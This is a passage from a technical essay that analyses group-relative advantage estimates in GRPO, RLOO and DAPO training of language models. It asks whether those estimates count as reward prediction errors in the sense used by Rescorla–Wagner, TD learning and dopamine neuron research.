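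Larger groups still aren't always better. With a fixed number of completions per training step, doubling the group size halves the number of prompts, so the update depends more on which prompts are in the batch. Zhou and colleagues show that the error from sampling prompts grows in proportion to $G$, while the error from the estimated baseline shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, so an intermediate group size is best.

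### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. With 0/1 rewards, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, the probability is below 1% at a success rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.01. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run in which 554 of 800 groups had equal rewards, 438 all wrong and 116 all correct.

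For a problem that the model almost always solves, an error of zero is right because the reward was fully expected. But a model with a success rate of 0.1 will get every completion wrong in 43% of its groups of eight. A learner that knew the true value would assign each of these completions an error of $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. GRPO and RLOO assign zero because they estimate the expected reward from the same failures. Their zero error means only that the rewards in the group were equal, which is weaker evidence than if the rewards had matched a prediction made in advance.

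These groups also waste computation. Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with only correct completions kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the update, which made it noisier. Their method, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization), removes such groups through dynamic sampling. The model writes a group of completions for each prompt in a batch, and a program scores them. The trainer discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and puts the rest in a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, the trainer draws new prompts and repeats the process. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages, which DAPO still divides by the standard deviation.

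Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one after another and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%, four other changes brought this to 42%, and dynamic sampling brought it to 50%. The gain from dynamic sampling was the largest from any single change, although its size could depend on the order of the changes. The extra sampling hardly lengthened training, because the model needed fewer steps.

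*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) later found the opposite. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the runs with dynamic sampling improved less than those without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove all the correct completions for a prompt and leave the inferior ones. DAPO's published rule can't do that, since it keeps or drops whole groups, and every group it keeps contains at least one correct completion. The result is still some evidence that the filter doesn't help in every setting, but the cause is unclear.

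### Is the mean biased once these groups are gone?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the group mean misjudges the value in exactly the groups from which the model learns. Their theorem concerns mixed groups, those with at least one correct and at least one wrong completion. For these groups the average of the group mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}\big] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G}$$

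In mixed groups, the expected group mean is above $p$ when $p$ is below 0.5, equal to $p$ at 0.5, and below $p$ when $p$ is above 0.5. Since the advantage is the reward minus the mean, advantages in these groups are on average too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones.

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of eight with equal rewards | Average mean of the mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 0.129 |
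| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.176 |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 0.824 |

We can check the row for $p = 0.1$ without the formula. Over all groups of eight, the mean averages 0.1. It is 0 in 43% of the groups, so it must average $0.1/0.57 = 0.176$ in the other 57%. (Groups with eight correct completions are too rare to matter.) Every mixed group overestimates the value here, because even one correct completion in eight gives a mean of 0.125. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $p$ is below $1/G$. They also calculate that for group sizes from two to eight, and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, a mixed group overestimates the value more than 78% of the time.

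The theorem is correct, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the mean is unbiased over all groups. The bias comes from selecting groups by their outcome. Suppose a pollster asks eight people at a time about a party with 10% support and throws away every poll that finds no supporters. The remaining polls will overstate the party's support, even though the pollster chose the people properly.

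Does the selection distort what the model learns? The obvious reply is that the missing groups had zero advantages, so they never contributed to the update. Write $\hat g$ for the update from one group with unscaled advantages. It is zero in every group that is not mixed, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = P(\text{mixed})\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}\big], \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}{P(\text{mixed})}$$

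For a single prompt, then, dropping the other groups makes the average update longer and leaves its direction alone. The RLOO advantages for $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$ show how this fits with a biased mean:

| | Error from the exact value | RLOO, mixed groups | RLOO, all-wrong groups | RLOO, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | +0.9 | +0.9 | none occur | +0.9 |
| Wrong completion | −0.1 | −0.192 | 0 | −0.1 |

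A wrong completion gets nearly twice the proper penalty in a mixed group and no penalty in an all-wrong one. A little over half of wrong completions fall in mixed groups, so the average penalty is exactly the proper 0.1. Correct completions show no bias in RLOO. In GRPO their advantage averages 0.79 instead of 0.9, only because including a completion's own reward in the group mean scales its advantage by 7/8.

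A weakness of this reply is that $1/P(\text{mixed})$ differs between prompts. It is 1.76 at a success rate of 0.1 and 1.01 at 0.5. If a trainer kept sampling the same hard prompt until a mixed group came up, that prompt would count 76% more than before, which would change the direction of the combined update. DAPO avoids this by replacing the dropped groups with groups from new prompts. Suppose half the prompts in the pool have a success rate of 0.1 and half have 0.5. Hard prompts produce fewer mixed groups, so they make up only 36.5% of the filtered batch, but each of their groups contributes 1.76 times as much on average as before filtering. The other 63.5% contribute 1.01 times as much. Both products are 0.64, up from 0.5 without filtering, so the two kinds of prompt keep equal weight and the whole update is 1.28 times as long.

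For unscaled advantages, then, the reply holds as long as the replacement prompts come from the same pool. It also answers part of an objection in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which criticizes DAPO for discarding hard and very easy prompts and so narrowing training to those of medium difficulty. The filtered batch does contain more medium-difficulty prompts, but the filter doesn't change the prompts' relative weights in the average update. The paper is right that the filter doesn't help the model learn from very hard prompts. At a success rate of 0.01, a group of eight is mixed only 8% of the time, with or without a filter, so *Reinforce-Ada* proposes sampling more completions for such prompts. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation does change the prompts' relative weights, but it does so even without a filter.

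Yang and colleagues agree that their condition "does not alter the optimization trajectory". They nevertheless propose a correction, called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy over recent batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi_i = \lambda\,\exp\!\big(\pm\,|\bar r - C|\big)$$

The sign is positive for correct completions on prompts whose group mean is below $C$, and for wrong completions on prompts whose group mean is above $C$. Otherwise it is negative. The correction therefore strengthens the rare successes on hard prompts and the rare failures on easy ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction, and a value of 1.3 worked best.

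In their tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in groups of eight averaged 46.5% on five mathematics benchmarks without the correction and 48.7% with it. The gain on each benchmark was statistically significant over five training runs. The correction produced similar gains with other models and with two variants of GRPO.

These gains probably do not come from removing the bias. In a group with one correct completion in eight, a true success rate of 0.1 and a running accuracy of 0.5, the unscaled advantage of the correct completion is 0.875, close to the exact error of 0.9. The correction multiplies this advantage by 1.89 to give 1.65, which is much further from 0.9 and larger than any prediction error can be with 0/1 rewards. The proof that the correction reduces bias assumes a $\lambda$ that suits the prompt, but the experiments use one $\lambda$ for all prompts.

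The experiments also support this. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the bias at $p = 0.1$ from 0.076 to 0.023, yet the average score rose only from 46.5% to 47.0%. If the bias were holding training back, removing more than two thirds of it should have helped more. A more likely explanation is that the correction gives extra weight to rare outcomes, which may be a good way to train but is different from making the expectation more accurate.

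The bias also depends on how often scores tie. Reward model scores usually vary continuously, so two completions almost never get exactly the same score. Nearly every group then contributes to the update, and no selection occurs unless the trainer also discards groups whose scores are merely close.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some rewards violate the second condition, that a completion's reward depend only on that completion. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so some developers give a bonus to completions that differ from the others in their group. Each completion's reward then depends on the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean from such a reward changes what the model learns to do.

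The group mean is still an unbiased estimate of the average reward in a group, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the rewards are related. But it is no longer a valid baseline. Williams's theorem implies that even a bad estimate can be a valid baseline, but the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires that it not depend on the completion being scored. Suppose completions earn a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. A very different completion earns a bonus and also raises the others' bonuses, since they now differ from it. This increases the leave-one-out mean, which lowers that completion's own advantage. The baseline therefore depends on the completion, and the proof no longer applies.

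To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues separate the reward that a completion can expect for itself, $\text{own}(y)$, from the total reward that the others in its group can expect, $\text{ext}(y)$. For any reward that treats the other completions alike, the average update has the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\big(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

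The true gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = 1$, so it gives a completion full credit for its effect on the other completions' rewards. REINFORCE without a baseline has $\alpha = 0$. GRPO and RLOO have $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$, so they penalize a completion for raising the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues therefore compare GRPO to a tournament, in which a player gains as much from a rival's loss as from a good score.

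For a bonus based on how much pairs of completions differ, GRPO keeps a fraction $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the bonus's proper weight. That is 3/7 in groups of eight, 1/3 in groups of four and zero in groups of two. For example, suppose each completion's reward in a group of two is its quality times $1 + 2d$, where $d$ is 1 if the two completions differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 get 2.4 each, and two identical ones get 0.8 each. The two rewards are equal in either case, so every advantage is zero and the model can't learn that different answers are worth three times as much.

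Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward was highest when the distribution of its answers matched that country's. They trained the model for 200 steps with 256 completions per step, then measured the squared distance between its distribution and the country's on 510 new questions. They also tested a corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each completion with the change it makes to the group's reward.

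| Squared error after training (untrained model: 0.197) | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than no training at all. On 97% of the test items, it gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but their error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO. REINFORCE without a group baseline reached 0.131, so using the group mean made the results worse overall here.

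On NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended writing, Gao and colleagues rewarded quality multiplied by diversity. The untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. After training in groups of two, it gave 2.65 with GRPO and 4.56 with Team-GRPO. Individual answers were better with GRPO, with an average quality of 9.04 against 8.51 for Team-GRPO, as one would expect if the diversity bonus had dropped out of the GRPO update.

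None of this applies when a program marks each answer right or wrong independently of the others, as is usual in mathematics and code. Other rewards depend entirely on comparisons within the group. If a completion's reward is the share of the others that it beats, and there are no ties, the group mean is always 0.5. This equals the expected reward exactly, but it is the same whether the model handles the prompt well or badly.

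## Can there be a reward prediction error without temporal-difference learning?

A reward prediction error can exist without temporal-difference (TD) learning. The Rescorla–Wagner error, the reward on a whole trial minus the reward the animal expected, dates from 1972, about a decade before Sutton and Barto introduced TD learning. An unscaled group-relative advantage has the same form. A TD error can also occur earlier, when the expectation changes before any reward arrives. Some of the best-known findings about dopamine depend on these earlier errors, which have no counterpart in GRPO or RLOO.

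### One error per trial

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that rats learn very little about a signal that adds no new information. For example, if food always follows a light, and the experimenter later adds a sound to the light, the rats learn almost nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits blocking with establishing that prediction errors drive learning, because an animal that only linked events close together in time would have learned about the sound too.

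Rescorla and Wagner's rule explains blocking. Each signal $i$ has a strength $V_i$. After a trial with reward $R$, the strength of every signal present on that trial changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(R - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

The sum runs over all the signals on the trial, and we can read it as the reward the animal expects. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ reflect how noticeable the signal and the reward are.

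Suppose that juice worth 1 follows a light, and that $\alpha\beta = 0.5$. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the light's strength rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the strength rises to 0.75. On the third the error is 0.25 and the strength rises to 0.875. After many more trials the strength is close to 1. If a sound now accompanies the light, the animal already expects the juice, so the error is almost zero and the sound gains almost no strength.

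The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not bootstrap, because each correction moves the expectation towards a reward the animal received rather than towards another prediction. In GRPO and RLOO, a completion corresponds to a trial and the prompt to the signals, so the advantage has the form of a Rescorla–Wagner error.

This can also be called a TD error if we treat the whole completion as a single action. Nothing follows that action, so the next value is zero and the TD error is $R + 0 - V(x)$. But TD learning is named for comparing predictions made at different times, and with only one step there is no later prediction to compare with the first.

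### An error before any reward arrives

Because a TD learner makes a separate prediction for each moment, it can have an error when the light comes on and prospects improve.

For example, we can divide the trial into a light, a pause and the juice. We assume that there is no discounting and that each prediction moves halfway towards its target. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the expectation just before it stays at zero.

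| Trial | Rescorla–Wagner error | TD error at the light | TD error as the pause begins | TD error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Dopamine as a temporal difference error* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) describes the same process. On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the error of 1 raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the expectation therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as the pause begins. This jump is an error without any reward, and it raises the prediction for the light to 0.25. On the third trial the light produces an error, and eventually the whole error occurs at the light. At the juice, the TD errors are the same as the Rescorla–Wagner errors.

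The error moves gradually from the juice to the light because a bootstrapping learner updates its prediction for the light only from its prediction for the pause. A Monte Carlo learner would raise both predictions to 0.5 after the first trial, since the juice followed both moments. On the second trial, its predictions would jump by 0.5 at the light, stay level through the pause, and fall 0.5 short of the juice. An error at the light therefore requires predictions at more than one moment, but a learner can acquire them without bootstrapping.

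Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give a practical reason for an animal to bootstrap. If it waited for all the rewards on a trial before correcting its predictions, it would have to remember which predictions to change. Software that trains a language model can wait for the score because it stores the whole completion.

### Adding up the errors along a completion

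The trial-level error and the TD errors are also related by simple arithmetic. Suppose a completion has $T$ steps, the only reward $R$ comes at the end, and there is no discounting. Each TD error before the last is just the change in the prediction, and the last one compares the reward with the final prediction. When we add them, every prediction except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

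$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t &= \big[\hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0)\big] + \big[\hat V(s_2) - \hat V(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[R - \hat V(s_{T-1})\big] \\
&= R - \hat V(s_0)
\end{aligned}$$

The TD errors add up to the reward minus the predicted value of the prompt. For example, a model might start a mathematics problem well, make a slip in the algebra, notice and correct it, and then give the right answer:

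| Point in the completion | Predicted reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.375 | |
| Good first step | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Slip in the algebra | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Correction | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Right answer, reward 1 | | +0.1 |
| Sum | | +0.625 |

The sum is $1 - 0.375 = 0.625$, the unscaled advantage of a correct completion in the earlier group of eight with three correct answers. The sum does not depend on the intermediate predictions.

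A group-relative advantage therefore estimates the sum of the TD errors along a completion, although the trainer never calculates any of them. Its only additional inaccuracy comes from estimating the prompt's value with a group mean or leave-one-out mean. If each TD error is a reward prediction error, it seems reasonable to call their sum one too, since it is the error over a longer stretch of time. The sum doesn't show that the slip lowered the expected reward and the correction raised it, and losing that detail affects how efficiently the model learns.

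### A critic without bootstrapping

Generalized advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, can produce single TD errors, their full sum, or anything in between. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed their analysis of it while training simulated robots to run and stand up. The advantage of the action at step $t$ is

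$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later TD errors count. With $\lambda = 0$, the first step of the example gets only its own error, 0.125. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no discounting, it gets $0.125 - 0.15 + 0.175 + 0.0125 = 0.1625$. With $\lambda = 1$ all the errors count in full, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage becomes

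$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$$

or 0.625 for the first step. The critic now supplies only a baseline. No later prediction stands in for the reward, so the advantage does not bootstrap.

This makes the update much less sensitive to a bad critic. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.8 after the first step instead of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the first step's advantage rises from 0.125 to 0.425, although the step was no better. With $\lambda = 1$, it stays at 0.625. Schulman and colleagues prove that the average update is unbiased at $\lambda = 1$, however inaccurate the critic is. With a smaller $\lambda$, an inaccurate critic generally introduces bias, but the update is less noisy.

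PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and a critic fitted to final rewards uses no bootstrapping, but it still has a learned prediction and a difference between that prediction and the reward. Few people would say that changing $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 stops the critic from making prediction errors. A reward prediction error therefore does not require bootstrapping, which is one way to learn a prediction.

GRPO and RLOO keep the same baseline throughout the completion. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that when only the last token earns a reward, the return is the same from every token. In the example, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ subtracts a new prediction at each step and gets advantages of 0.625, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, while GRPO gives all four steps an advantage of 0.625.

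### What the dopamine recordings require

Schultz and colleagues review the monkey recordings in more detail. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Over several days of training, the burst of firing moved from the juice to the light. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed such responses.

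In another experiment, the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, and the bursts returned. The monkey received the reward it expected on the trial, so a trial-level error would be zero.

| Finding | Trial-level error | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Burst after unexpected juice | Explains it | Explains it |
| No response to expected juice | Explains it | Explains it |
| Drop in firing when juice is missing | Explains the drop, not its timing | Explains both |
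| Burst at the light | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Burst when juice is early or late | Does not explain it | Explains it |

The simplest TD models don't match one result of the timing experiment. After early juice, they would still predict juice at the usual time, so firing should drop when none came then. But the neurons showed that drop only when the juice was late. A model can avoid this mismatch by cancelling the prediction once the juice has arrived.

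*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test of TD errors, using a task with several steps. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the TD error should have been largest in the middle. The responses of dopamine neurons closely followed this pattern. A single error for the whole trial does not predict how the response should change from step to step.

The burst at the light has no counterpart in GRPO or RLOO. On a fully learned trial, the TD errors add up to 1 if the sum starts before the light and to 0 if it starts just after. A group-relative advantage is like the second sum, because it covers only what happens after the prompt. An unusually easy prompt raises the model's expected reward, so a TD learner that made predictions across prompts would have a positive error when the prompt arrived, but GRPO has none. Omitting this error doesn't bias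 the policy update, because the model's actions didn't produce the prompt.

The trial-level part of the comparison has good quantitative support. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) had monkeys look from a central point to a target at a time of their choosing during a four-second trial. The monkeys earned water only if they moved their eyes within an unsignaled time window. Moving in the first part of the window earned them 0.2 ml, and moving in each of the four later parts earned 0.02 ml more than in the one before. The window shifted about every 100 trials, so the monkeys kept getting rewards larger or smaller than their recent ones.

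Bayer and Glimcher then calculated which combination of the current reward and the previous ten best predicted each neuron's firing just after the reward. The history of rewards significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons they analyzed. Across all the neurons, firing reflected the current reward minus a weighted average of the previous six or seven, with the most recent counting most. This weighted average is close to the running average Williams described for REINFORCE. The group mean instead weights every reward equally, which makes sense because the same version of the model wrote all the completions.

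The match held only when the reward was better than the average or slightly worse. When it was much worse, the neurons stopped firing. They fired only about five times a second at rest, so they had little room to signal a larger negative error. A group-relative advantage has no such floor, and a wrong completion on an easy prompt can receive a large negative advantage.

The experiment doesn't show that dopamine neurons compute only a trial-level error. It measured firing after the reward, when trial-level and temporal-difference errors are equal if the predictions are the same. The neurons also fired at the tone that started each trial, but this burst didn't vary with the size of the coming reward. Bayer and Glimcher attribute the lack of variation to the uncertain timing in their task.

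### Do dopamine neurons signal prediction errors at all?

Reward prediction error is still the leading account of dopamine, but some neuroscientists now think it is wrong. Even if they are right, reward minus expected reward would still be a prediction error, and GRPO would still use an estimate of one. But the claim that the brain's dopamine signal works in the same way would be false.

The most direct challenge comes from *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward and checking whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The paper compares this idea with TD learning in eleven tests that measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, a region where the evidence for prediction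 errors had been strongest.

In the first test, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although the first drops should have caused the largest prediction errors because the mice had no reason to expect them. Neither a trial-level error nor a TD error can be larger for a partly expected reward than for the same reward when it is completely unexpected, so the result is a problem for both. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response probably didn't grow just because they learned to like the sugar.

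Some of the other tests focus more narrowly on TD learning. Jeong and colleagues looked for a dopamine response that moved gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, as in the table of TD errors above. They found instead that the response to the cue grew, although they acknowledge that another recent study reported a gradual shift. The lack of a shift would be evidence against one-step bootstrapping, but not against Monte Carlo learning, which wouldn't produce a shift. In another test, two cues came before the reward, and a laser suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their TD model predicted that the mice would not learn, but every mouse did.

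Jeong and colleagues' own model includes errors about how often events occur, so they do not reject prediction errors in general. They also concede that a TD model with different assumptions about how animals represent time might fit their data. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original account "probably too simple" but argues that a broader kind of prediction error can explain several awkward findings, such as the steady rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. It accepts that other findings seem to need a different explanation.

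*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) defends forward-looking prediction with an experiment on mice that had learned to link a cue with a reward. The mice then received extra rewards, either without warning or after a different cue. A learner that only looks back from rewards should weaken the link in both cases, because both kinds of extra reward come without the original cue. In the experiment, unannounced rewards weakened the link more than cued ones did. A forward-looking learner would behave this way because unannounced rewards raise the reward it expects even without a cue, so the original cue adds less to its prediction. A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the findings reaffirm TD errors.

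*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature. Two cues that lead to the same reward may come to seem alike to the mouse, so an extra reward after the second cue would partly protect the first cue's link with reward. Backward-looking learning could therefore produce the same result, so the experiment is weaker evidence for TD learning than the commentary suggests.

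A newer finding is hard for both Rescorla–Wagner and TD learning to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second, so learning depended on total training time rather than the number of pairings. Either rule could reproduce this with a step size that grew in proportion to the time between rewards, but neither explains why it should.

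## Does a prediction have to be made before the outcome?

A baseline can serve as a prediction even if it is computed after the outcome, as long as the outcome doesn't affect it. RLOO's leave-one-out mean meets this condition. GRPO's group mean doesn't, because it includes the reward of the response being scored, but subtracting it from that reward gives the same error as RLOO up to a constant factor. A bigger difference from animal learning is that neither method uses its errors to improve an expectation.

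The main conceptual objection to calling a group-relative advantage a prediction error is that no prediction was made. The program averages the rewards only after it has them all, uses the average for one update and then discards it.

### Sampling seven completions first

The timing is the easier part of the objection to answer. We reasoned out the answer ourselves, assuming that the model samples completions independently and that the grader scores each one without reference to the others.

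In the earlier group of eight, three completions were correct. Suppose the trainer had sampled seven of them first, found two correct, and recorded 2/7 (about 0.286) as the expected reward for the eighth. The model then writes the eighth completion, which is correct, so the error is +0.714. Almost anyone would call that a prediction error. RLOO samples all eight at once and gives the same completion the same advantage. Since no completion affects another, the order doesn't change how often any combination of baseline and reward occurs, and no statistical test on the rewards could distinguish the two procedures.

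This works for one completion at a time. Only one of the eight can come last, but RLOO computes each completion's baseline as if that completion had come last. The eight advantages therefore always sum to zero, whereas the errors from a real forecast don't have to.

A trainer who wanted real forecasts could compare each completion with the average of those before it. The first completion would then have no baseline, and the second would have a baseline made from a single reward. A baseline made from $k$ rewards adds $1/k$ to the variance of the error, as a proportion of the reward's own variance. For the last seven completions in a group of eight, the average addition is

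$$\frac{1}{7}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{7}\right) \approx 0.37$$

or 37%, against 14% in RLOO. Making the forecasts in a real order would therefore produce noisier errors.

GRPO's group mean can't be a forecast, whatever order the completions arrive in, because it includes the reward it is compared with. In a group of one, it would equal that reward, and the error would always be zero. But without scaling, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's forecast errors multiplied by a constant, which is 7/8 in a group of eight. The argument fails when rewards depend on the rest of the group, because the other seven completions' rewards would change once the eighth arrived.

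### Comparisons that people make afterwards

*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) describes the brain's success signal as reward minus expected reward and points out that this signal always arrives after the decision. Animals therefore also do the subtraction after the decision, although the expectation comes from earlier trials.

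People also learn by comparing their results with information they get only afterwards. *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues, 2007) reports brain scans of 54 people playing an investment game. After each bet, the players could see what other bets would have earned. The gap between the best possible outcome and the actual one is called a fictive error. Larger fictive errors led to larger changes in the next bet and correlated with activity in brain regions that receive dopamine.

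*Keeping up with the Joneses* describes an even later comparison. Players saw a partner's choice only after learning what they themselves had earned. The partner's choice didn't affect the players' payoff, but the comparison influenced their next bet and correlated with activity in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. Neither effect appeared when the partner was a computer that invested at random, so the effects may reflect social comparison more than reward learning in general.

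These experiments show that a learning signal can use information that arrives after the outcome, but not that such a signal is a reward prediction error. Lohrenz and colleagues treat the two as different. Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, also separated the two in behavior. When players used a mental strategy to reinterpret the game, fictive errors influenced their investments less, but reward prediction errors influenced them as much as before.

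A group-relative advantage doesn't fit the fictive label very well either. The actual outcome minus the best possible one is never positive, but a group has both positive and negative advantages. The other completions also aren't hypothetical, since the model wrote them and learns from them too.

### An error that corrects no expectation

The other part of the objection is harder to answer. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, the error corrects the expectation, and a critic also learns from the difference between its prediction and its target. GRPO and RLOO have no stored expectation to correct, so the next group mean changes only if the policy has changed.

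We constructed a simple example to show how these two kinds of change differ. Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of a correct answer, and a success rate of 0.375. Its baseline is the exact success rate, and its step size is 1. We compare it with a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose prediction is also 0.375 and changes by a tenth of each error.

| | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
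|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| New Rescorla–Wagner expectation | 0.4375 | 0.3375 |
| New success rate of the policy | 0.470 | 0.408 |

A Rescorla–Wagner error moves the expectation towards the reward, so an animal expects less after a wrong answer. A policy update instead pushes the expected reward up by making the policy less likely to repeat the mistake. In a language model, a single update may still lower the success rate, because penalizing one wrong completion can make other wrong completions more likely. On average, though, a small update raises the prompt's value $V(x)$ by about $\alpha\,\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

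If the policy's step size were zero and its success rate stayed at 0.3, a learner's average of all its past rewards would have a standard error of 0.005 after a thousand groups of eight. The thousandth group mean would still have a standard error of 0.162, the same as the first.

On the other hand, a group mean is computed from new samples each time, so it has no lasting bias for errors to correct. If we replaced the model with a much better one, a stored expectation would be too low until enough new rewards came in, but the next group mean would be centered on the new success rate. So sampling again can keep a prediction up to date without error correction.

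Some evidence suggests that the brain also has signals better suited to changing a policy than to correcting a prediction. In *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (2011), activity in the striatum moved in opposite directions with the reward people received and the reward they had forgone, and did not follow the reward they expected. The paper interprets this activity as a signal for learning preferences between actions, which is close to what GRPO does, rather than a prediction error that updates the value of each action. The parallel with GRPO therefore weakens the case for calling the advantage a reward prediction error.

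### Why a synapse may need an expectation for each stimulus

An expectation can also matter for learning without predicting anything ahead of time. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, studied learning rules for synapses, the connections between neurons. In these rules, recent activity on both sides of a synapse leaves a temporary trace $e$, which is a proposed change in the strength of the connection. A success signal $S$, sent to every synapse, then determines how much of the change takes effect. The average change in strength is

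$$\langle \Delta w \rangle = \text{Cov}(S, e) + \langle S \rangle\,\langle e \rangle$$

The covariance term strengthens activity that tends to come with higher reward. The other term depends only on the two averages, not on which activity earned the reward, so it usually interferes with learning.

A rule can remove this unwanted term if its trace averages to zero. This is true of REINFORCE, whose trace is the gradient of the log-probability, and of a synaptic rule called R-max. The average trace isn't zero for R-STDP, a simpler rule based on the order in which the two neurons fire. The success signal must average to zero instead, which it does if it equals the reward minus the expected reward.

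A single expectation for all stimuli isn't enough, because it will be too low for one stimulus and too high for another, just as a single running average is too low for an easy prompt and too high for a hard one. The success signal then doesn't average zero for either stimulus, and the unwanted term returns with opposite signs for the two.

Frémaux and colleagues simulated five neurons that had to respond to an input with a particular one-second pattern of firing. With one running average of the reward, R-STDP could learn a single pattern but not two. Small differences between the two average rewards grew until performance returned to its starting level. With a separate running average for each stimulus, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. R-max could learn without separate averages, but it did better with them because its updates were less noisy.

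In a version of the task that used movement paths instead of firing patterns, one running average was enough if the network practiced the same stimulus for 500 trials at a time. A GRPO group is like a very short block of this kind, with one prompt, several attempts and an average that applies only to those attempts. But language models update by a rule more like R-max, so they need a separate expectation for each prompt only to reduce noise.

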